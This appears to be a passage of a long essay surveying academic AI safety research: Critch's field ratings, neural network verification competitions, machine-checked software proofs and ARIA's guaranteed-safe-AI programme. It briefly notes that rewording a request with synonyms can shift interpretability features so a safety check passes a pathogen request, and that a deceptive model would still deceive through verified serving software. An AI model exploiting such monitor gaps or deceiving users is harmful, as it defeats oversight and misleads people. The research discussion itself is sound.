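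The examples do not support the claim that the two groups are equally productive, but they are also weak evidence for Shlegeris's 70%. Leech drew on an exhaustive review for the community's work but only on his memory for academia's. The two results from 2019 were also new, and the people judging them belonged to the community that produced them. A fairer comparison would search both literatures over the same years and ask people from outside both groups to judge the results.

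Still, the list is some evidence against the idea that academics mostly do routine work on established problems, which is one reason for discounting their research heavily. AIXI and Gödel machines are abstract theories of intelligent agents, the kind of work that people worried about unsettled foundations say is missing.

### Critch's scores by field

Leech applied a single SL to all research on the safety of present systems, although some fields are presumably more useful than others. His list of relevant fields came from a research agenda by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. Later in 2020, Critch scored ten fields for their helpfulness to "existential safety", meaning the prevention of AI risks as grave as human extinction. He also scored how neglected each field was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores, which are all out of 10, entirely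 subjective.

| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Agents that learn by trial and error alongside one another | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
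| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Doing a task without causing unwanted changes | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model and why | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Avoiding unjust treatment of people or groups | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
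| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for AI's effects | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch expected most of the risk to come from many AI systems and institutions interacting, so he gave higher scores to research that would help society govern them. Interpretability scored 8 partly because institutions that can see how one another's AI systems work may find it easier to cooperate. He also thought governments find it hard to demand something of companies until researchers have shown it can be done. Preference learning scored 1 because he expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers and thought progress in alignment would speed up the release of powerful systems.

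That last judgement is very contestable. If there were a cheap, reliable way to align AI systems, more of the systems in use would be aligned, and developers would gain less by cutting corners. Someone who thinks the main danger is a single misaligned system would probably score preference learning much higher.

The low score for robustness is disputed too. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made robustness one of four main areas of safety research, alongside monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which covers wider problems such as malicious use. They treated risk as a combination of how severe and common a hazard is and how exposed and vulnerable people are to it, and argued that robustness reduces vulnerability. Their category is broader than Critch's, since it includes deliberate attacks as well as unusual conditions. They also wanted to make attacks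 harder for future adversaries, including powerful AI systems. The disagreement is therefore partly about what robustness includes, but Hendrycks and Mazeika also cared more than Critch about how an individual system might fail.

If the fields differ as much as Critch thought, the mix of researchers can matter as much as their number. As a rough illustration, if his scores are read as proportions, a researcher in interpretability counts as 0.8 units and one in out-of-distribution robustness as 0.1. A thousand researchers split equally between the two fields would then count as 450 units, while 900 in robustness and 100 in interpretability would count as only 170.

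A high score for a field doesn't mean that most of its output is useful, either. Critch rated the value of contributing to a field, and recommended interpretability to people who would work on it with existential safety in mind. The commenter on Leech's essay who worked with radiology clinics estimated that more than 90% of research on explaining AI systems had very little value for understanding how they work, and so no relevance to existential safety. Both could be right, because a newcomer might choose the useful part of the field, while a count of everyone already in it would include the rest.

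Some of Critch's forecasts of how neglected each area would be look accurate so far. He expected interpretability to become much less neglected, and it has the most papers of any safety topic in the 2026 conference classification. Alignment training, which overlaps with preference learning, has the second most. Agent foundations, which he expected to stay neglected, has only 27 papers.

However, paper counts are only a partial test. Much work on agent foundations appears outside conferences, and Critch thought MIRI alone was responsible for about half of the field's progress. He also judged neglect partly against how much research he wanted to see. He gave human-robot interaction a higher neglect score than its size justified because he hoped most AI researchers would move into it. He also said he might lose enthusiasm for interpretability if all the work turned to commercial or military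 aims, so thousands more papers wouldn't necessarily satisfy him.

### What a headcount leaves out

Leech noted that intellectual impact isn't proportional to headcount and that some universities are better places for safety work than others. His model covered only computer science and left out industry, whose published AI research he put at about a tenth of academia's by number of papers. He asked a commenter for figures on companies' unpublished research.

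Counting researchers also ignores diminishing returns. One commenter suggested that general research makes many later problems easier, so past work in AI deserves real credit for progress on alignment. But as a field grows, its researchers spread across more questions, and each additional researcher is less likely to work near alignment unless it becomes one of the field's main interests. On this view, the next academic to join could contribute very little even if the average one has contributed a fair amount.

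If useful output grows with the square root of the number of people, four times as many researchers produce twice as much. The 1,170 relevant academics then produce about 34 units and the 100 explicit researchers produce 10. The 80% discount reduces the academics' output to about 7, which gives the explicit community 59% of the total, compared with 30% when output is proportional to headcount. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but it changes which group contributes more even though the relevance discount stays the same.

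Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that work on reliability doesn't have steeply diminishing returns in reducing existential risk. They measure reliability in "nines", so that a 90% chance of success is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each extra nine cuts the chance of failure to a tenth. But their argument is about the value of more reliable systems, while the commenter was concerned with how much progress an extra researcher makes. Another nine could be valuable even if it took far more people to achieve than the last one.

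Leech's formula also adds together work on problems that may all need solving, so the total can be high even if one of them is neglected. Uneven progress might even do harm. In the comments on his essay, Leech drew on Ben Garfinkel's point that research on specifying the reward an AI system learns from can also make the system more capable. Leech wrote that it is easy to imagine that much progress of this kind would be dangerous without matching progress on inner alignment, which means making sure that the trained system adopts the intended goal.

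A few results may also account for most of the value. If every relevant researcher had the same small chance of producing one, academia's size would be a great advantage, even if nearly all of its papers were useless for safety. But a researcher's chance may depend heavily on whether they are trying to solve the problem. Leech thought that how often scientists solve a problem inadvertently deserved its own essay. He wondered whether ordinary academic research might resemble ordinary charity, which many effective altruists think achieves far less than giving aimed at the greatest impact.

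The answer may differ between kinds of problem. The commenter who described diminishing returns expected progress on fundamental mathematical or philosophical questions to come from academics who were free to follow their interests and happened to know the right things. The commenter thought that making a particular advanced system safe would be more like engineering, and that only the people building it would understand what it needed. The comment added that the Wright brothers wouldn't have had much to say about making a modern jet safe. If that is right, outsiders could supply much of the theory behind safe AI but very little of the final engineering, and no single value of SL would describe both.

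## Proving properties of neural networks

Nobody can observe Leech's SL, the fraction of work on present systems that will carry over to far more advanced ones. But we can at least see how far the methods of neural network verification have got, because the field publishes the results of an annual competition on networks of known size.

### The problem

A verification problem consists of a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The task is to show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, or to find an x for which it doesn't. In the stop-sign example, X might contain every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 2 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, and Y might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first.

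Testing can find a counterexample, but it can't show that none exists. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one or two levels, there are more than 10^2,000 possible images, which is too many to test them all.

If a network computed only weighted sums, a verifier could combine them into one weighted sum of the inputs and calculate its largest value. But networks also contain nonlinear units, most often ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Each ReLU is therefore either on or off. Once these states are fixed, the network is a weighted sum, but n ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of states. For 300 ReLUs that is about 2 × 10^90, although many can never occur.

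Better programming won't fully remove this difficulty. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built from logical formulas. Each formula is a list of conditions, and the problem, known as 3-SAT, is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Manino turned each formula into a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so that a certain output is possible only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists believe that no such program exists. In practice, verifiers only need to be fast on the networks people train.

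### A toy network

Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. It holds because y is the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1. Real networks rarely simplify like this, so a verifier has to work from the individual units.

Interval arithmetic tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic doesn't record that the two units reach 1 at opposite ends of the range.

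Linear bounds keep it. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, which proves the property. Bound propagation extends this to a whole network. The verifier bounds each unit's output above and below with linear functions, then substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until the bound on the network's output depends only on its inputs.

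Zonotopes track the same connections differently. The 2026 paper *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* explains that a zonotope represents every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, each between −1 and 1. In the toy network, ReLU(x) becomes x/2 plus an unknown amount between 0 and 1/2, and ReLU(−x) becomes −x/2 plus another unknown amount in the same range. The x terms cancel when these are added, so y lies between 0 and 1.

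Splitting the input at 0 also works, even with plain intervals. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and y is at most 1. When x is between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and y is again at most 1.

Sometimes linear bounds aren't enough and splitting is necessary. Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and subtracts one of two identical units from the other, giving z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. Any line that stays above ReLU on this range must be at least 1/2 at x = 0, and any line that stays below it can be at most 0 there. If the verifier bounds the two units separately, it therefore can't prove that z is less than 1/2. If it splits the range at 0, each unit is exactly linear on each half, and the verifier can prove that z is 0.

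Branch and bound combines the two methods. The verifier first tries to prove the property from bounds alone. If that fails, it splits the problem into two cases, on either an input range or a ReLU, and computes tighter bounds for each. It then splits any case it still can't prove. Proving every case proves the property. If every case needs another split, the number of cases doubles each round, reaching about a million after twenty rounds and about a trillion after forty.

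Good bounds reduce the number of cases because they can prove a property early and can show that a unit stays on, or stays off, for every input in X, so that it needs no split. One set of problems in the 2026 competition shows how much splitting adds. It includes networks rewritten to have fewer of these stable units without changing what the networks compute. On this set, a deliberately simple tool that uses bounds without splitting proved 28 of the 96 properties known to hold, while the winning tool, which does split, proved all 96.

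### From Reluplex to CROWN

Reluplex, a 2017 program by Guy Katz and colleagues, extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving systems of linear constraints, to handle ReLUs. It considered a unit's two cases separately only when necessary. They tested it on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that uses 45 networks. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 trained parameters. It takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice to the pilot.

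The ten properties described sensible advice. One is that the network must not report that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 combinations of network and property in the competition's version, with a limit of just under two minutes per combination.

A separate line of work began in 2018 with CROWN, which propagates linear bounds like the ones in the toy example. Among its successors, α-CROWN adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the final bound, and β-CROWN incorporates the results of each split into the bounds. Later versions added constraints that rule out impossible combinations, and extended splitting beyond ReLUs to other nonlinear functions. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, runs on graphics processors and can handle many branches at once. Zico Kolter,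 whose group's papers were at the centre of the dispute over the bibliographic database, co-wrote three of the papers behind it.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, has run since 2020. The 2026 edition listed 13 tools, and its main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Most teams chose a machine whose single graphics card had 24 gigabytes of memory, which is modest by the standards of AI companies.

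A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each set scored 100. α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344 out of 2,400. It solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one wrong answer.

That percentage depends heavily on the mix of problems. Almost a third of the problems came from safeNLP, a set with very small networks, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. Without safeNLP, the percentage is 91%. The table shows how much the results vary.

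| Problem set | What the networks do | Parameters | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classify sentences from numerical summaries | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | Advise pilots on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| ViT | Classify images with small transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| ml4acopf | Predict settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 68 of 69 |
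| Traffic signs | Classify road signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classify images | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Classify images | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| VGG16 | Classify images | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every problem on VGG16, by far the largest network in the table, but far fewer of the problems on the transformers, which are nearly 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most units stable. The team that proposed the transformer set had removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, so 62% understates how often the tool succeeds on such networks. For the traffic signs, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, and no tool proved that a sign classifier was robust on any of the 45 problems.

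People can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One set of verification problems used image classifiers trained this way. When each colour value could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, the smaller of two networks classified 84% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that for 66% it stayed correct under every allowed change. With changes of up to 8 levels, the figures for a network of the same design fell to 57% and 35%. Even for networks designed to be verifiable, 5% of attempted proofs were unfinished after 1,000 seconds.

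The competition also shows that a tool's claimed proofs aren't always reliable. When tools disagree, the organisers accept that a property is false only if a tool produces a working counterexample, so a false proof can earn points if no tool finds one. One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. That result is doubtful, because the set has hardly any known counterexamples that could expose a mistake, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) had already noted, in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, that Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, could report proofs for problems in the same set where counterexamples were expected.

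Ladner and colleagues included problems with known answers to catch such errors, and they hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check. Many verifiers also model networks as using exact arithmetic, but computers round each result, so a proof with a very narrow margin may not hold for the running program.

The field has grown in some respects since 2024. By 2026, the number of tools in the competition had risen from 8 to 13, and the number of problem sets in the main track from 12 to 24. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 sets for 2025. α,β-CROWN won in all three years. A new format for stating properties lets researchers compare two networks, or one network's outputs on two inputs. But the largest network is still VGG16, whose problems date from 2022.

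Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, didn't exist a year earlier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers found no wrong answers. It relies on techniques that academics had developed over the previous decade, so its success suggests that combining known methods now takes much less work. It is weaker evidence about whether AI can find the new methods that larger networks will need.

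### How far this is from language models

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as VGG16. Some recent open models have about a trillion. The competition's transformers are a better comparison, because language models are also transformers. GPT-3 is more than two million times their size. Those small transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers replaced a standard component with one that is easier to verify.

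The properties also differ greatly from those that matter most for very capable AI. Most of the image problems are about whether small changes to an input can alter the answer. Other problems are about whether a controller keeps a drone stable, whether a predicted setting for a power grid breaks its physical limits, or whether an estimate of a part's remaining life stays within a given range. Such proofs are useful for an aircraft or a power grid, but the properties that one of Leech's critics had in mind, such as not manipulating people, still have no formal statement that a verifier could check.

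safeNLP comes closest to the safety of language models. One of its networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with requests for medical advice. Each problem covers a range of numerical summaries that includes those of several rewordings of one sentence. However, a much larger language model produces the summaries, and the proof doesn't cover that model. The range also contains points that correspond to no sentence at all, so some of the 662 counterexamples may never arise in a real conversation. The team behind safeNLP suggests using verified networks like these to filter what reaches a larger system. That would be a modest but real contribution, as long as people didn't mistake a proof about the filter for a proof about everything behind it.

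Two papers from the Technical University of Munich, both from September 2026, go further and build on interpretability to try to prove properties of language models themselves. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word draws on the others. Interpretability researchers usually work out what a head does by looking at individual inputs. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the head would still do the same thing if the numbers representing every word changed slightly.

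Their method relies on a head's attention weights always adding up to 1. Suppose the weight is between 0.5 and 0.7 on word A, 0.3 and 0.5 on word B, and 0.2 and 0.4 on word C. Taken separately, these ranges allow A and B to tie at 0.5. But A and C together take up at least 0.7, which leaves at most 0.3 for B, so A always gets the most attention. As in the toy network, the proof works because it accounts for how the quantities depend on one another.

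Zhang and colleagues applied this to the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in its first layer that attend to repeated words. On 60 test sentences with a repeated name, one head provably kept its focus under very small changes in every case, while the other did so in only 1.7%. Someone looking only at the original sentences could easily have treated the two heads as equally dependable.

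The proofs cover only tiny changes, though. When the changes were twice as large as in that comparison, the first head still passed in 95% of cases, but it failed when they were four times as large. By the paper's calibration, even these larger changes cover only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different word, so the proofs don't show what happens when someone changes a single word of the sentence.

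Their results for several layers, or for the whole model, are also weaker than strict proofs. The first-layer results follow from mathematical bounds alone, but for deeper layers Zhang and colleagues estimated one source of error from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexamples in 450 checks, but sampling can miss rare failures, and ruling those out is the main reason to want a proof. The method certified 41% of cases on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, although attacks had failed to break 91%. Each case took about 45 minutes.

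Ladner and Althoff (2026) examined a different weakness in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers often explain a language model through a simpler stand-in network, trained to reproduce part of the model's computation using features that people can name. The explanation's accuracy depends on how closely the stand-in matches that computation. Ladner and Althoff first showed, on GPT-2 and four newer small models, that rewording a sentence can change which features are most active. In one example, replacing words with synonyms changed the main features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so a safety check that relied on them would have let a dangerous request through.

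They then used verification to bound the difference between GPT-2 and its stand-ins, one layer at a time, across a whole set of reworded inputs, and repeated this for other models. In GPT-2, the match got worse in later layers. Direct attacks also found larger differences there, so loose bounds don't fully explain the decline. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. Some of that instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of the mildest rewordings.

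Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that verifiers can't yet follow a set of inputs through the full model, so for each layer they built a set around the internal values that the reworded inputs produced. The resulting guarantees cover individual layers, and only for values within these sets. They don't prove that an explanation of the whole model is right, or that the model will behave safely.

### Does it count?

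Counting research by topic would include all of this work, along with Katz's verifier, but it would give a proof about a 13,000-parameter aircraft system the same credit as one about a language model.

Judged by who uses it, this research still contributes little to the safety of very capable AI. The competition is a reasonable place to look for users, since anyone can propose problems they need solved. Most of the problems with named proposers came from universities. Others came from Los Alamos National Laboratory and the aerospace company Collins, which wants to verify networks that predict when aircraft parts will wear out. None of these problems, and none of the 13 tools, came from a company known for building large language models or from an explicit safety organisation. Such groups may use verification without taking part, but their main models are probably too large for them to rely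 on it. Methods that give only probabilistic guarantees, such as randomised smoothing, can handle larger networks.

The Munich papers are the best evidence that this could change. Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff also work on CORA, a verifier that entered the competition and can handle problems such as keeping a car at a safe distance. They adapted the same kind of mathematics to test the stand-in networks that safety researchers use, including one that OpenAI trained for GPT-2. This is the kind of transfer Leech had in mind, but so far it is only academics applying their methods to the safety community's tools. It will count as use only if safety researchers start to rely on the results.

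A single SL for verification would therefore be misleading in Leech's formula. Almost none of the field's proofs apply directly to advanced AI, because each covers one network and one set of inputs. The methods carry over better, as the Munich papers show, but so far only to small language models and to properties much narrower than safety. Anyone who gives the field a high SL today is mostly assuming that the methods will scale.

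## Proving software correct, and proposals for AI with guarantees

Computer scientists were proving ordinary programs correct long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Ordinary programs are easier to verify in one way, because programmers usually write each line for a reason and a proof can follow that reasoning. But the proofs took so much labour that few developers used them. Language models may now be greatly reducing that labour, and some researchers hope to use such proofs to make advanced AI safer.

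### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical proofs in a language so precise that a computer can check them. Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are well-known examples. The user describes a program, states a theorem about it and supplies a proof. A small component, the checker, then tests every step against fixed rules of logic. The checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether an expert worked it out or a language model guessed it.

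Suppose a program sorts numbers by taking them one at a time and inserting each into its place in a new list. The user first proves that inserting a number into a sorted list keeps it sorted. The new list starts empty, which counts as sorted, and every insertion keeps it that way, so the result is sorted however many numbers there are.

This theorem is still too weak. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it too, and the checker would accept the proof. The specification must also require the output to contain exactly the same numbers as the input. Only someone who knows what the program is for can notice that this requirement is missing.

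### Why few people used proofs

One of the best-known large proofs is for seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls each program's access to memory and hardware. In 2009, seL4's developers reported 8,700 lines of C code and about 165,000 lines of refinement proof, or 19 lines of proof per line of code. A refinement proof shows that the code does only what a simpler, more abstract description allows. Adding one feature to the kernel took about a person-year of re-verification.

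Alastair Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, cites these figures in an account of why formal methods had so little practical effect. He worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, then turned to fuzzing, which is running a program on many random inputs to find bugs. Fuzzing provides no guarantees, but it worked on software with millions of lines of code, and developers fixed the bugs he found.

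Donaldson blames the failure of formal methods mostly on scale. One study of seL4 and other large projects suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the theorem, so a theorem twice as long needs a proof about four times as long. Automatic verifiers save people from writing the proofs, but the number of states they have to consider can grow exponentially with the size of the system. Amazon Web Services also found that small edits could stop a verifier from verifying code it had previously verified, and engineers on one of its products said this had delayed releases.

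Software verification also faced practical obstacles. Researchers often built tools for simplified programming languages, and making them work on real code took a lot of effort and earned little academic credit. Few people knew how to use a proof assistant, and those who did found it hard to divide up the work, since a change in one place could break proofs elsewhere. The computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had predicted some of these problems in 1979. They argued that real programs keep changing, and saw no reason to think a modified program would be easier to verify than the original.

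### Proofs written by language models

Donaldson thinks AI has made writing proofs more practical, because proofs are hard to find but easy to check. A model can propose a hundred wrong proofs and waste only time and computing power. He describes the best models of late 2025, in his case Claude Opus 4.5, as a step change. With AI help, he proved a sizeable theorem in Lean, which he had never used before. He also sees growing evidence that models can repair proofs after someone changes the code, which would considerably weaken the 1979 argument. He is less hopeful about automatic verifiers, because a language model can't reduce the number of states a system can be in.

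This is mainly one expert's experience, and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds his current work on AI-written proofs. Test results are more mixed. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote Rocq specifications for 164 short programming tasks and asked six models to prove that each specification accepted the correct outputs for particular inputs. On the first input for each task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 30% of the time and the newer Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 73% of the time. The tasks had an average of 756 test inputs each, and Opus 4.5 succeeded on every input for only 20% of tasks. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, did so for 30%.

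These results don't contradict Donaldson's, because the models had at most three attempts at each proof, whereas a researcher working with a model can keep going. But they suggest that the models still needed a lot of help. Larger programs may be harder still. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) cites another group's benchmark, on which success fell from over 58% for single functions to under 4% for programs made of several functions, which include most useful software.

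### Guaranteed safe AI

As proofs have become easier to produce, they have encouraged a more ambitious idea called guaranteed safe AI, which Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. The framework has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that sets out which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is right.

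Take a neural network that uses batteries to keep an electricity grid close to its normal frequency of 50 hertz. A very simple world model might be

next error = x + u(x) + d,

where x is the present error in hertz, u(x) is the correction the network makes, and d is a disturbance from changes in supply and demand. The world model must also say how large d can be, for example at most 0.1 in either direction.

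The specification might be that the error never exceeds 0.5 hertz if it starts at no more than 0.2. To prove this, the verifier must first show that the network always removes at least half of any error up to 0.2. Network verifiers solve problems of this kind, and this one has only one input. If the error starts at no more than 0.2, that leaves an error of at most 0.1. A disturbance can add at most another 0.1, so the next error is also at most 0.2. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the error never reaches 0.5.

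The argument that the error stays within 0.2 is a certificate, which is evidence that can be hard to find but is easy to check. Other certificates limit the probability of harm. Suppose a danger score is never negative, never rises on average from one step to the next, and is at least 1 in every harmful state. If the score starts at 0.001, the probability of ever reaching a harmful state is at most 0.001. Researchers can train a neural network to find such a score, then use a separate program to check that it has these properties.

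Both guarantees depend on the world model. If a power station fails and shifts the frequency by 0.6 hertz in one step, the grid can leave the safe range even though the proof is valid. The specification can also be incomplete. If the network could disconnect customers as well as run batteries, it might keep the frequency steady by cutting off a hospital, and the specification would not forbid it.

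### ARIA's programme and Keystone

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 to develop guarantees like these for advanced AI. Its founders hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper", a system that would verify its safety. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA changed course because AI had progressed faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled a plan to give £18 million to a non-profit for machine-learning work and moved the money to tools that help AI agents produce formal models and proofs.

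ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. Universities are involved in 16 of the 22 theory projects on a June 2026 list. The programme's first application is cybersecurity, and by December ARIA was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each system they verify. An attack that succeeds despite a valid proof would reveal something that the specification or its assumptions had left out.

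Projects funded through the cybersecurity call include Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland. Donaldson and his collaborators aim to build verified software for serving language models, meaning software that takes in users' requests, runs the model and returns its answers. Many people's requests can share one graphics processor, so a fault in this software could let one customer interfere with another's session or stop the service for everyone.

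Donaldson likes this target because it has an unusually clear specification. A language model calculates the next token (a word or part of a word) by applying a known mathematical function to its weights and the preceding text. Computing this function directly would be slow, so real systems use shortcuts, such as reusing stored calculations for requests that begin with the same text. Keystone's researchers want to prove that a system with such shortcuts still computes the right function. They will have to decide how to treat rounding, since a fast program may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results, but that is a technical question with possible answers.

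The proof would cover the software that runs the model, but not the model's behaviour. If the model's weights make it likely to deceive its users, perfectly verified software will still deliver the deceptive answers.

### The specification objection

This gap is the main objection to relying on formal methods for AI safety. In the comments on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the critic who said nobody could specify "doesn't manipulate us" also said that researchers were adapting existing methods to neural networks and looking for simpler ways to model how these programs run. The critic argued that this work left out the question of what to prove, which researchers working explicitly on safety, such as Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, were studying. Another reader noted that Christiano himself had suggested formal methods could help avoid catastrophes.

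Such a definition is hard to write. A rule against stating falsehoods would still let someone manipulate people with carefully chosen truths, while "never change a user's beliefs" would rule out teaching. A better definition might refer to whether users would approve of the influence if they fully understood it, but then the world model would have to predict what people would think in circumstances that never arise. Nobody knows how to do this with anything like the precision of the grid example.

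Li and Song make the same point about ordinary software, where verifiers can prove explicit claims but not vague intentions. Donaldson disagrees with an influential 1990 article that called the mathematics of specification easy, because he has found specifications harder to write than it suggested.

Supporters of formal methods can reply that many useful properties are much narrower and can be specified without defining manipulation. An engineer can specify that only approved programs may read the file containing an AI model's weights, that a user must log in before an agent can open a database, or that a chip follows its published instruction set. Ammann's list of possible applications includes cryptographic libraries, operating-system kernels and the software built into hardware.

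For properties that are harder to define, ARIA is also funding tools to help people express what they want and find mistakes in the result. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the work of proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so people will need to examine these with particular care. Some specifications also involve choices about how much risk is acceptable, and to whom, so part of the programme studies how the people affected could help decide. This may improve the specifications, but it doesn't answer the objection, because people can agree that they don't want AI to manipulate them and still have no definition of manipulation to give a verifier.

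### How well models write specifications

The other hope is that language models can turn ordinary descriptions into formal specifications. Yang and colleagues tested this on the same 164 tasks. In one, a program must sort the items at every third position in a list and leave the others where they are. A full specification must require the output to contain the same items as the input, with those at every third position in order and the others unmoved.

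Each model received a description of the task and a correct program. Yang and colleagues first checked whether the model's specification was valid Rocq, then used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to try to prove that it accepted all the correct outputs. They also checked whether it accepted any of ten wrong outputs per task. The last column of the table shows how often each model completed the proofs for specifications written by human experts.

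| Model | Specifications in valid Rocq | Specifications that passed every test | Human specifications the model could prove on every correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 4% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 2% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 15% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78% | 28% | 30% |

The best score was 28%, but the experts' own specifications scored only 30% with the same model doing the proofs. Many of the failures therefore probably reflect the difficulty of the proofs rather than errors in the specifications. Most of the clear mistakes were invalid Rocq, which the proof assistant reports immediately and a model may be able to correct. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

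The test was also easier than writing a safety specification because the tasks were small and the models could consult a correct program to work out the specification. Nobody has such a program for "doesn't manipulate us". Passing the tests also doesn't prove that a specification is right. When Gemini judged that a specification rejected a wrong output, Yang and colleagues accepted its judgement without a formal proof, so some specifications that were too loose may have passed.

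In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in AI agents (systems that use language models to carry out tasks). On one benchmark, models translated ordinary descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25–34% of the translations had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues note that such translations are usually valid in form even when the meaning is wrong. This is worse than a syntax error, because a verifier can then prove the wrong property and create false confidence.

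A proof checker can't catch these mistakes, because it only checks that the proof supports the theorem as written, and the theorem about the program that returns an empty list passes that check. The risk increases if one AI system writes both the specification and the proof, since a loose specification is often easier to prove. Donaldson recommends particular care in such cases, and suggests reviewing specifications and testing them on random inputs.

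Li and Song propose doing without formal specifications. Their system produces structured notes, written largely in ordinary language, on what each function in a C program requires and does. A language model then uses these notes to look for memory errors. In preliminary tests, this worked better on several kinds of program than giving the model all the code at once, though some kinds remained difficult. The method may be good for finding bugs, but its results depend on the model's judgement. It therefore loses the main advantage of AI-written proofs, that nobody has to trust the AI that wrote them.

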